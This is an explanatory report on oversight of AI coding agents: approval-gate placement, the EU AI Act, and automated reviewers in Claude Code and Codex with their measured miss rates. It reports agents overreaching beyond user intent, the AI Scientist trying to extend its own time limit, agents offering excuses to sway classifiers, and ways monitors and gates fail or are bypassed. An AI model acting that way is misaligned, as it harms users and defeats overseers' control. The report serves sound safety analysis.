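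For the shop, a deny rule might block deleting the live database, and an allow rule might let the agent run the tests. The developer would review the deployment and any action nobody had anticipated. Sending unanticipated actions to a person is a cautious default, since nobody has estimated their risk, but it can produce many prompts if the allow rules are too narrow.

Reversibility and impact together roughly measure the loss that cannot be undone. The scheme leaves out how likely the agent is to be wrong and whether the reviewer would notice. This makes it easier to apply, but it can ask people to make decisions they are bad at judging. If a potential loss is very large and the reviewer would rarely spot the problem, a deny rule or a sandbox is safer than a gate. Huang and Zhou tested whether their framework could describe agent systems in four fields, including lending and healthcare triage,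 which doesn't show how much harm the gates would prevent.

Guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority comes close to the full rule. It asks organisations to define the points at which an agent needs human approval, and lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Unusual behaviour is a useful addition because it can signal that the agent is more likely than usual to be wrong. An irreversible action that is routine for one agent may deserve a closer look when another agent attempts it for the first time.

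The international experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 also recommended considering how sensitive an action is, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Relaxing them makes sense for frequent actions with limited consequences. If an agent has restarted a service hundreds of times without trouble, its users have good evidence that it can handle restarts.

That evidence doesn't carry over to other actions. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends keeping a separate record for each kind of action and widening the agent's authority one level at a time. The record should include the changes reviewers made before approving, because otherwise an agent could have a perfect approval rate even if every database query it wrote needed correcting. It should also include what happened afterwards. Jarmak found a proposed threshold of about 95% approval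 without changes, but no measurements to support it. An agent that barely met that threshold would still need correcting in about one deployment out of 20.

Jarmak recommends always requiring human approval for irreversible actions with wide effects, no matter how many routine successes the agent has had. Simple statistics support this. To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 deployments seriously wrong, a company would need about 3,000 deployments in a row without a serious error, which would take more than eight years at one a day. Jarmak also points out that a record describes only the model, prompts and software that produced it, so the company would have to assess the agent's reliability again after an upgrade.

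### Harmless steps that add up

A rule applied to one action at a time can allow every step of a harmful sequence. In the invoice example from the office-assistant experiment, copying the raw rows into a file did no lasting damage, and the user wanted a file sent to the auditor, but the combination of the two steps was harmful.

Here the harm happens at one identifiable moment, when the file leaves the company. A gate at that point can work if the request shows where the contents came from. A gate at the copying step would stop the agent earlier, but it would also interrupt all the copying that never leads to a disclosure.

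Harm can also build up without any decisive step. Suppose the shop's agent issues 500 refunds of $20 each, and the shop can't recover a mistaken refund. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong and the reviewer notices 80% of errors, a gate before each refund is worth only 16 cents, too little to justify a stop. But the refunds total $10,000, and reviewing all of them would prevent $80 in losses on average, the same as for the deployment.

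The best place for a gate depends on how the errors occur. If the agent makes unrelated mistakes, about five of the 500 refunds will be wrong, and a reviewer would have to look through most of the list to find them. Showing the reviewer the whole list once, before any money goes out, would at least avoid 500 separate prompts.

But there might instead be a 1% chance that the agent has misread the refund policy and gets every refund wrong. A gate after the first ten refunds would then limit the loss to $200 if the reviewer noticed the problem. With an 80% chance of the reviewer noticing, the gate would be worth 1% × $9,800 × 80%, or $78.40. Agents probably make many errors of this kind, because they apply the same misunderstanding repeatedly.

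Software can also keep a running total and stop the agent when the total reaches a limit. This prevents an agent from getting around a $1,000 approval threshold by making eleven payments of $100. Huang and Zhou describe a broader version, "Blast Radius Control", for actions that are safe individually but dangerous together. It nests several limits: a sandbox around the agent's process, restrictions on files and network access, caps on how often the agent can call outside services, and a total budget. These limits don't depend on anyone recognising a harmful sequence, but tight ones also block legitimate work.

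### Gates at the edge of the project

Many of the most damaging actions move work out of a place where the user can still change it. Jarmak recommends starting with the decision that turns proposed work into an outside effect, such as a merge, a deployment, a publication, a change to data or contact with a customer. Jarmak notes that a checkpoint after a deployment can only document the result.

| Gate before | What becomes hard to undo | What the reviewer needs to see |
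|---|---|---|
| Merge | Often little at first, but other work soon builds on the code, and some projects deploy merged code automatically | The exact changes and the results of tests that the agent has not seen |
| Deployment | Changes to live data, and whatever customers do under the new version | The exact version, any change in how the product behaves, and a tested way back |
| Payment | Money that has gone to the wrong recipient or paid for the wrong thing | The recipient, amount and details of the order, next to the original request |
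| Message | The disclosure of information, and what the recipients do with it | The recipients, the full text and the source of any attached data |

These gates are few enough that a person may have time to read each request. They also give the reviewer something definite to judge, unlike many clicks or shell commands. But they come late, so if the agent misunderstood the task at the start, the reviewer can prevent the harm but not the wasted work. A reviewer who hasn't followed the run also may not know enough to object.

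For the shop, a reasonable compromise would be two approval gates instead of five. The developer would see the proposed rounding change before the agent built on it, since early mistakes take the most work to redo, and would approve the finished version before it went live. Choosing the library version would not need its own gate as long as the work stayed on the developer's computer, but the deployment request would have to mention the new refund rules. If the developer objected then, the agent would have to adapt the shop's code to the older library. That would take some time, but no customer would have lost money.

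There is little direct evidence for these placements. No experiment has compared how much harm different placements prevent. Jarmak, who grades the support for each recommendation, found four sources in favour of putting checkpoints where a person can still change the outcome, but rated none of them as strong. The main argument for gates at these points is that nobody can approve an action after it has happened.

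### Making sure that a "no" stops the agent

A well-placed gate can still fail if actions can bypass it. Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions that an agent was not allowed to make, but an audit found ways around it. Some scripts kept running when a required component was missing, and some commands could run without the check that the queue was supposed to enforce. The system could report that an approval step existed even when actions bypassed the person.

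Jarmak lists four conditions for a working gate, taken from an earlier framework for human oversight. The reviewer must be able to stop or change the action, have access to the relevant facts before the action takes effect, be free to exercise judgement, and intend to do the job. Even with perfect software, a reviewer facing an impossible deadline may not be free to exercise judgement. The first condition is the easiest to test, because someone can reject a real request and see whether the action still happens.

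The approval should also apply only to what the reviewer saw. If the agent changes the code while it waits, it should have to ask again. Designers must decide what else stops during the wait. An agent that continues with dependent work may have acted on its proposal by the time a rejection arrives, but stopping every agent in a company because of one question would hold up unrelated work. If a gate can't record conditions, it should treat a conditional yes as a no. Otherwise, the work may go ahead without the promised fix, as it did at Manji's startup.

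### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include those for certain uses in hiring and credit scoring. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people responsible must be able to monitor the system, override or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

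These requirements cover roughly the same factors as the expected-loss rule. Risk and autonomy affect how likely an error is and how much damage it does. Article 14 also covers the chance that the reviewer notices an error, because overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But awareness may not be enough. In the survey of coding-agent users, developers who had heard of incidents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely.

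For most high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't specify where in a run a person must give approval. A company could comply by combining monitoring, approval gates and the power to reverse decisions, if the combination suits the risk. This flexibility makes sense in a law that covers many kinds of system, but it leaves companies with the hardest design decision, which is where to put the gates.

Remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, is the exception, because an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person independently noticed 80% of false matches, the pair would notice 96%, but if each noticed 13.6%, the pair would notice only 25%. Real pairs would probably notice fewer, since people tend to miss the same difficult cases. The two-person requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration,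 border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Human oversight required by a policy may not work in practice. Jarmak cites a 2022 study by Green that compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people work with computers and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. Article 14 at least requires designers to make oversight possible, not just assign it to someone.

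None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. All the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national arrangements, which made compliance a heavier burden than legislators had expected. A coding agent at a small online shop would probably not count as high-risk even then.

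## Can an automated reviewer replace the person at the gate?

With only two approval gates, the shop's agent could still take dozens of actions that nobody checks. A person can't review them all attentively, but a second AI model can check each one in seconds. The automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex stop most clearly dangerous commands, and in the one direct comparison, Claude Code's reviewer stopped far more of them than people did. These reviewers do much worse when an action is dangerous only because of what the user meant or because of something the user never mentioned.

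### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode doesn't review everything. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post sorts tool calls like this:

| Tool call | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files, or anything a narrow allow-rule covers | Goes ahead without review |
| Creating or editing files inside the project | Goes ahead without review |
| Everything else, such as shell commands, web requests, outside services and files elsewhere on the computer | Goes to the classifier |

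Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because reviewing them would slow routine coding and developers can inspect them later through version control, software that keeps a history of changes to the code.

The classifier works in up to two stages. In the first, a model gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is no, the action goes ahead. If it is yes, a second stage reasons through the same material before reaching a verdict. Most actions pass the first stage, so few have to wait for the slower second one.

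Both stages apply a written policy with more than 20 rules on what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or interfering with other people's work. A few exceptions allow harmless actions that match a rule. The classifier must also decide whether the user authorised the action. According to Anthropic's current settings guide, a direct and specific request can authorise a production deployment, but no request can authorise sending secrets to an outsider while auto mode is on.

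When the reviewer blocks an action, the run continues. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. In non-interactive use there is nobody to ask, so Claude Code ends the run.

### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

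The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic wants it to judge the action itself, so it does not see what the agent writes about those calls, because a plausible excuse could sway the verdict. For example, an agent about to delete something might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion earlier.

The classifier doesn't see the results of tool calls either, since a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an outsider. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks suspicious.

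The classifier got worse at catching overreach when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results. When Anthropic left out both those and the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions of any combination tested, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

With the results hidden, the classifier lacks information it needs to judge some actions. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it. Anthropic has since added some context. According to its announcement, by August the classifier could check the state of a project's saved and unsaved changes before a command that might discard work. It also reads the project's standing instructions, so a line such as "never force push" applies to both the agent and the classifier.

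A subagent's instructions come from another agent, but inside the subagent's session they look like messages from the user, so everything the subagent does could seem authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, and reviews the subagent's actions again before the results come back.

### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026:

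| Test set | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. Long runs would hardly be possible without it. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach the twenty-block limit after about 235 tool calls on average at a false-positive rate of 8.5%, and after about 5,000 at 0.4%.

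The 17% is the most relevant figure for overreach, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. (The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier might also be more likely to miss.

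A 17% miss rate also weakens the three-block limit. If each attempt at overreach had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that made three attempts would have a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because the classifier's input includes earlier tool calls, but the limit still can't guarantee that a persistent agent stops before doing damage.

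### Reading a vague request as consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as permission for the new one.

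The classifier's instructions already say that a general request doesn't authorise a specific dangerous action. Anthropic tried rewording them but found no fix that did more good than harm. The launch post, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also warned that the classifier might let risky actions through when the user's intent was ambiguous or it lacked context.

Models can do much better when the permissions are clear. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested automated reviewers on the same action with different evidence of authorisation. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee has delegated authority to issue it, and forbidden once that authority is withdrawn. Two of the eight reviewers judged all 160 test cases correctly. Neither was Anthropic's classifier, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that auto mode mainly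 struggles because people rarely say in conversation exactly what they are permitting.

Adding a second automated reviewer may prevent few wrong approvals while blocking many legitimate requests. Jing and colleagues also tested reviewers on 1,215 requests governed by formal access policies. The best one wrongly approved a single request. Requiring a second reviewer's approval eliminated that error, but the second reviewer rejected 171 legitimate requests that the first had allowed. Both reviewers had scored perfectly on the earlier 160 cases.

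### Harm in real sessions

The closest thing to evidence from everyday work is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored 7 or more on a scale from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (such as leaking a company's entire source code). Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

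The comparison was already weak because users had chosen their own mode. Restricting it to flagged sessions creates another problem, because Anthropic doesn't explain what gets a session flagged. If a block by the classifier was enough, the auto mode group would include many sessions in which the agent had only tried something harmless. That would lower the group's percentage even if auto mode had prevented nothing. Comparing all sessions, or randomly assigning users to a mode, would provide much stronger evidence.

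### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies more on a sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, edit them in an agreed folder and run local commands, but it must ask for approval to use the network or change files elsewhere. In Auto-review mode, a second Codex agent answers those requests in place of the user.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrated the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

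| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
| Refused, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. The ratio depends on the kind of work and how tightly the user has restricted the sandbox.

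OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a reviewer that receives more information than Claude Code's classifier, including relevant tool results and the updates the agent showed the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything, but rarely does. The extra information makes the reviewer more likely to identify whose job the agent is about to cancel, but also exposes it to the planted text and persuasive explanations that Anthropic removed from its classifier's input. No published test seems to compare the two designs on the same actions.

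Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one specific action that the reviewer refused. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

In Trębacz and colleagues' tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. It also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks actions users would allow, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because users approve dangerous actions too. Both figures are for the April version, which ran on GPT-5.4, and OpenAI released a new version around the start of August.

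OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee of security. It reviews only actions that need to leave the sandbox, so it doesn't check harmful actions inside the project folder. Internally, OpenAI requires Codex to run in a sandbox and restricts which internet addresses it can reach. Red-teamers, who deliberately look for failures, have found that both companies' reviewers allowed some harmful actions, and both companies have worked on fixes.

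### Independent tests of auto mode

Researchers outside the two companies have tested auto mode on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 maintenance requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files. Each request had a definite set of permitted targets among similar ones that were forbidden. Some requests named the exact job, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

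Claude Sonnet 4.6, working in auto mode in April 2026, attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| | All actions | Actions the classifier reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions attempted | 142 | 91 |
| Share of those allowed | 81.0% | 70.3% |
| Authorised actions attempted | 111 | 69 |
| Share of those blocked | 19.8% | 31.9% |

The columns differ because 93 of the actions were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. Of those edits, 51 were unauthorised. The benchmark kept its records of jobs and stored files in the project folder, so an edit could amount to cancelling a job or deleting a file. In many software projects, an edit changes only code that the developer can restore. Anthropic's reason for exempting edits is stronger for those projects than for ones whose files directly control live systems.

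Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They used one model and ran each request once. A language model judged the actions, and a person who rechecked 50 of them agreed with 44 of its labels. These limits matter more for estimating how often auto mode fails in general than for the conclusion that the classifier struggles when permission depends on exactly which job or file the user meant.

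Vague wording doesn't seem to fully explain the misses, because the miss rate showed no clear trend as requests became less specific. Ji and colleagues think the classifier checked for signs of risk, such as an action with many targets, rather than whether the user had authorised each target. Checking authorisation would require information about the surroundings that Anthropic had chosen to withhold from the classifier.

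Overall, auto mode made little difference on this benchmark. The agent safely completed 32.8% of the tasks with auto mode on and 29.7% with all permission checks off, a gain of about four tasks out of 128.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the Wu who surveyed developers about approvals) reports a second test of auto mode, with a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier. The results are therefore better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's models. Harm occurred in 14.8% of 682 tasks on an existing benchmark, and in 62.7% of 102 tasks in which a script or program also damaged a file that the user wanted to keep.

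The researchers also built a competing reviewer, Caper. It first runs each command in a sealed environment, records what changes, and gives the reviewing model a short report. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Using Caper inside Claude Code, with the same models, reduced the rates to 10.0% and 6.9%. The improvement was larger on tasks the researchers had built around effects that a command's text doesn't show, a design that favours their own system.

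The experiment also shows why a stricter reviewer wouldn't be enough. Every dangerous task was paired with one that had the same request and command but a harmless program. Caper's reviewing model wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks when it had the full conversation but no report of effects, and 1.0% with the report.

Trying a command out has limits, though. Software can restore files in a sealed environment, but it can't take back a payment or an email, so Wu and colleagues cut off network access during the trial. Actions that reach beyond a project, where a gate matters most, are therefore the hardest to test realistically.

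### Steady attention against shared blind spots

The best argument for an automated reviewer is that it doesn't get tired. In the study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and only the testers' rate fell as sessions went on. Anthropic also describes a long internal session in which the classifier stopped an agent from killing processes across roughly 2,000 containers, the isolated units in which cloud software runs. By that point in the session, a person might have approved the action out of habit.

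Automated review is also fast. The reviewing model in Wu and colleagues' test took a median of about three seconds per decision, while people in the office-assistant experiment took 16 to 39 seconds. According to Anthropic, teams using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though this may be because the most productive teams adopted it first.

This speed could improve safety if it leads people to keep some kind of check. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permissions altogether. Since mid-May, auto mode has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. For people who would otherwise bypass permissions, a reviewer that misses 17% of overreach is still a large improvement. But Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every request.

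An automated reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. In March, auto mode's classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6, which many people also used as the agent, and the reviewer in Codex is a Codex agent. A model that treats "clean up" as permission to delete when it acts may do the same when it reviews. Tests with planted commands would then overstate how well the reviewer works, because real overreach consists of actions the agent has already judged acceptable. Nobody seems to have measured this effect by comparing reviewers from the agent's own model family with reviewers from another.

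A more basic problem is that no reviewer can enforce a wish that the user never expressed. Under auto mode's published rules, the shop run would probably go like this:

| Step | Likely outcome in auto mode | What the developer would have said |
|---|---|---|
| Change the rounding rule | No review, because the file is in the project | The accounts team relies on that rule |
| Install the major version of the payment library | Allowed, because the developer asked for an update | Use the minor version, which leaves refunds alone |
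| Deploy | Allowed, because the developer asked for it by name | Wait until I have tried a refund |

The classifier would have applied its own policy correctly, and the agent would not have obviously overreached. A standing instruction about major updates would reach both models, but only if the developer had thought to write one.

### Keeping a person for the last step

Anthropic's March post says auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

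Auto mode won't necessarily stop for that review. A deployment that the user requested by name can go ahead, so the developer has to add the gate. An "ask" rule, described in Anthropic's settings guide, forces a permission prompt for a chosen command even in auto mode. It matches the start of a command, so it can miss the same action written differently. A small program that inspects the full command before it runs is a more reliable gate.

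The rule also has to cover the step that actually releases the work. By default, auto mode now lets the agent send changes straight to the project's main branch, which the March policy listed as an action to block. If the shop's hosting service automatically deploys whatever reaches that branch, a rule that covers only the deployment command would never trigger.

The expected-loss rule from the discussion of gate placement supports this division of work. An automated check costs little enough to run on many actions with small expected losses, but a stop that costs $10 of a person's time makes sense only for a few. With a rule on the release step, the shop developer would get one prompt after lunch instead of dozens during the run, and could still try a refund before any customer did.

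## Can plans, questions and interruptions replace step-by-step approval?

A single prompt before deployment lets the shop developer stop the release, but only after the agent has changed the rounding rule and chosen a library version. Agent products offer four other ways to bring a person's judgement into a run, or to repair the result, without a prompt for every action. Each does some of the work that a stop between turns used to do:

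| Substitute | Authorises the next action | Can correct the work | Keeps the person informed | Limits damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The general approach | Yes, before work starts | About intentions only | Only if the agent follows the plan |
| A question from the agent | Only what it asks about | Yes, on that point | On that point | Only if it asks before acting |
| An interruption by the user | No | Yes, if the user notices a problem | No | From that moment on |
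| Undo | No | After the fact | No | For changes that software can reverse |

Of the four, only plan approval always makes the agent wait, and it does so before the work has turned up any surprises.

### Approving a plan first

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent proposes an approach and waits for the user to accept it before changing anything. AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, a catalogue entry on the product, compares the agent in this mode to a simple chatbot. For the shop, a good plan would include the rounding rule and both versions of the payment library. If the plan said only "update the payment library", the developer would be approving the same work without learning about the refunds.

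Users seem to take plans more seriously than permission prompts. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of plans and only 3% of prompts, and takes the difference as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. But a plan also contains more to disagree with. Suppose a user objects to 3% of the individual decisions they see, and rejects any plan that contains at least one of those. The chance of rejecting a plan with 16 decisions is then:

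1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

The same level of attention could therefore produce both figures. People may also reject a plan just to ask for a revision. Neither rate measures how often people accept a bad plan.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came closer to measuring that. In the study, 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights. The assistant's plan was flawed in three tasks and correct in three. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action as the assistant carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither.

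Participants trusted most plans, good or bad. For the three tasks with flawed plans, they misjudged whether to trust the plan 73% to 97% of the time, depending on the task and the group. Being able to edit the plan didn't improve their judgement. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, so people can object to plans often and still miss what is wrong with them. Their edits also made the three correct plans slightly worse on average.

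This is how often each group ended up with a correct result:

| | Assistant acted alone | User checked each action |
|---|---|---|
| User could not edit the plan | 54% | 53% |
| User could edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

The people who edited the plan and then left the assistant alone did worst, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. This group is the most like a developer who approves a plan and then leaves the agent to run unattended. Step-by-step approval on its own did no better than leaving everything to the assistant.

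The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. One of the flaws was specific to this system, because the plan put two currency trades into a single step and the assistant could carry out only one action per step. A current agent would probably make both trades. People's readiness to trust a plausible plan is less likely to have changed, and better models probably write more plausible plans.

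### When the run departs from the plan

A correct plan doesn't guarantee correct work. In the study by He and colleagues, the assistant correctly carried out only 66.7% of the tasks with the best plans. In one of these tasks, booking a trip to Japan, the plan was right, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3% to 6% of these attempts succeeded when nobody checked the assistant's actions, and 22% to 23% when somebody did.

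Agents also change their plans when they run into obstacles. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, gives the example of the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A person who had approved the plan "run the experiments" could not have told from it that the system would try this.

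A product could stop the agent again whenever it departs from the approved plan. In the shop, the developer would then get to review a change to a rounding rule that the plan never mentioned. But the software would have to recognise the departure, and if the plan were vague enough to cover any fix for the failing test, no fix would count as one.

### Questions from the agent

An agent can also stop because it needs something from the user. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Claude classified the reasons for both kinds of stop, using samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common:

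| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
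| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the last reason listed for Claude resembles an approval gate. Offering a choice of approaches is more like what the shop's agent did when it found two versions of the payment library.

Claude stops to ask questions more often as tasks get more complex. Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns against overinterpreting it. Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and product features such as plan mode may affect the numbers. Usage data can't easily settle this because it doesn't show how often the agent should have asked and didn't.

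Ji, Zhang and colleagues tested that directly in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a separate study from the test of auto mode by Ji, Li and colleagues. They took 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code, and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how clearly they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or live system. The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same. Five combinations of model and agent product ran all the tasks with permission prompts switched off.

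When the request described the target in the vaguest terms, the agents still guessed and acted in 36% to 81% of runs, depending on the combination. When they did, they changed something the user hadn't meant 75% of the time, compared with about 10% when the request named the target exactly.

Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but the potential damage made little difference. They acted in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would have been contained and 64.0% of runs where it would have spread. Claude Code, running the small model Haiku 4.5, asked a question in 42% of the contained runs and 47% of the others. Ji and colleagues explain that an unclear target gives the agent something specific to ask about, such as which of three branches the user means, while a dangerous action with a clear target does not.

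Questions can only partly replace approval gates, because agents tend to ask when instructions are ambiguous, while gates are most valuable when an action is hard to reverse. The shop's agent might well ask which version of the library to install, but it has less reason to ask about the deployment, because the developer explicitly requested it.

The product around the model also seems to affect how often it asks questions. The same OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, another coding agent. In OpenCode, it more often stopped after analysing the task or describing what it would do. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for it. The test used mostly small models, and newer ones may ask more readily.

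### Questions that come too late

An answer is worth less once the agent has built on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, put this as an upper limit:

*value of an answer now* ≤ *value at the start* × (1 − *share of actions so far that depended on it*)

They then measured how quickly the value falls by removing a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplying it partway through the run, as if the user had just remembered to mention it. The results were clearest for short tasks of 6 to 20 actions that use outside tools. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

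| When the agent got the missing information | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An early answer about the goal recovered nearly all the lost success, but most of that benefit was gone if the answer came 30% of the way through the run. This is a good reason to settle the goal in a plan. Information about where to find data lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents could find some of it by exploring.

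These results don't hold for every kind of work. In Gulati and colleagues' code-repair tasks, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it, although the researchers say in their summary that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none. Each rate comes from only about 20 combinations of task and model.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that no model asks at the best time. That is probably right for questions about the goal, but the sessions used simulated office tasks, where the timing of an answer about the goal had made no clear difference.

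Asking more questions didn't bring more success. GPT-5.2, which asked more, completed 3% of its sessions and Claude completed 11%, though other differences between the models could explain this. A useful test therefore has to measure the quality of the questions as well as their number. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, penalises redundant questions for this reason.

### Interruptions by the user

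Users can also choose when to interrupt the agent. In Anthropic's data, people with about 10 Claude Code sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also auto-approve more. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from checking each action beforehand, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

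The interruption rate is consistent with that account but doesn't show how well the strategy works. Users sometimes interrupt for reasons other than catching mistakes, such as already having enough help. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction. If that share also holds for experienced users, they interrupted to supply one or the other in roughly 3% of turns. And if experienced users give the agent longer jobs, they have more time to interrupt during each turn, so the rate could rise even if they watched no more closely.

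A bigger weakness is that the agent carries on if nobody steps in. The developer at lunch can't interrupt a run they aren't watching, and even while watching, Summer Yue couldn't stop OpenClaw by messaging it.

Even a user at the keyboard may not know when to step in. Anthropic acknowledges that work becomes harder to follow and steer when an agent hands parts of it to subagents, because the user no longer sees a single sequence of actions. The 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues mostly relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One noticed that after half an hour to an hour, the agent would start doing things nobody had asked for.

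### What undo can reverse

If an agent has already made a mistake, the user may be able to restore an earlier state. Coding tools do this in three main ways:

| Method | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| File snapshot | The software saves copies of files before the agent edits them | Databases, outside services and any file it didn't copy |
| Version control | The developer or agent records successive states of the project and can return to any of them | Changes that nobody had recorded, and history that someone has overwritten |
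| Isolated workspace | The agent works on a separate copy, which the developer can merge or throw away | Anything the agent does outside the copy, such as over the internet |

An isolated workspace comes closest to limiting damage the way a stop between turns did. The agent can make a hundred bad edits there without affecting the main project, but the developer still decides whether to accept them in an end-of-run review, with all its weaknesses.

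None of these methods can take back an email, a payment or leaked data. The shop can send a correction, ask the supplier for a refund or replace a leaked password, but these steps only limit the consequences, and some depend on other people's cooperation. If a stranger has seen a customer's address, the shop cannot undo that.

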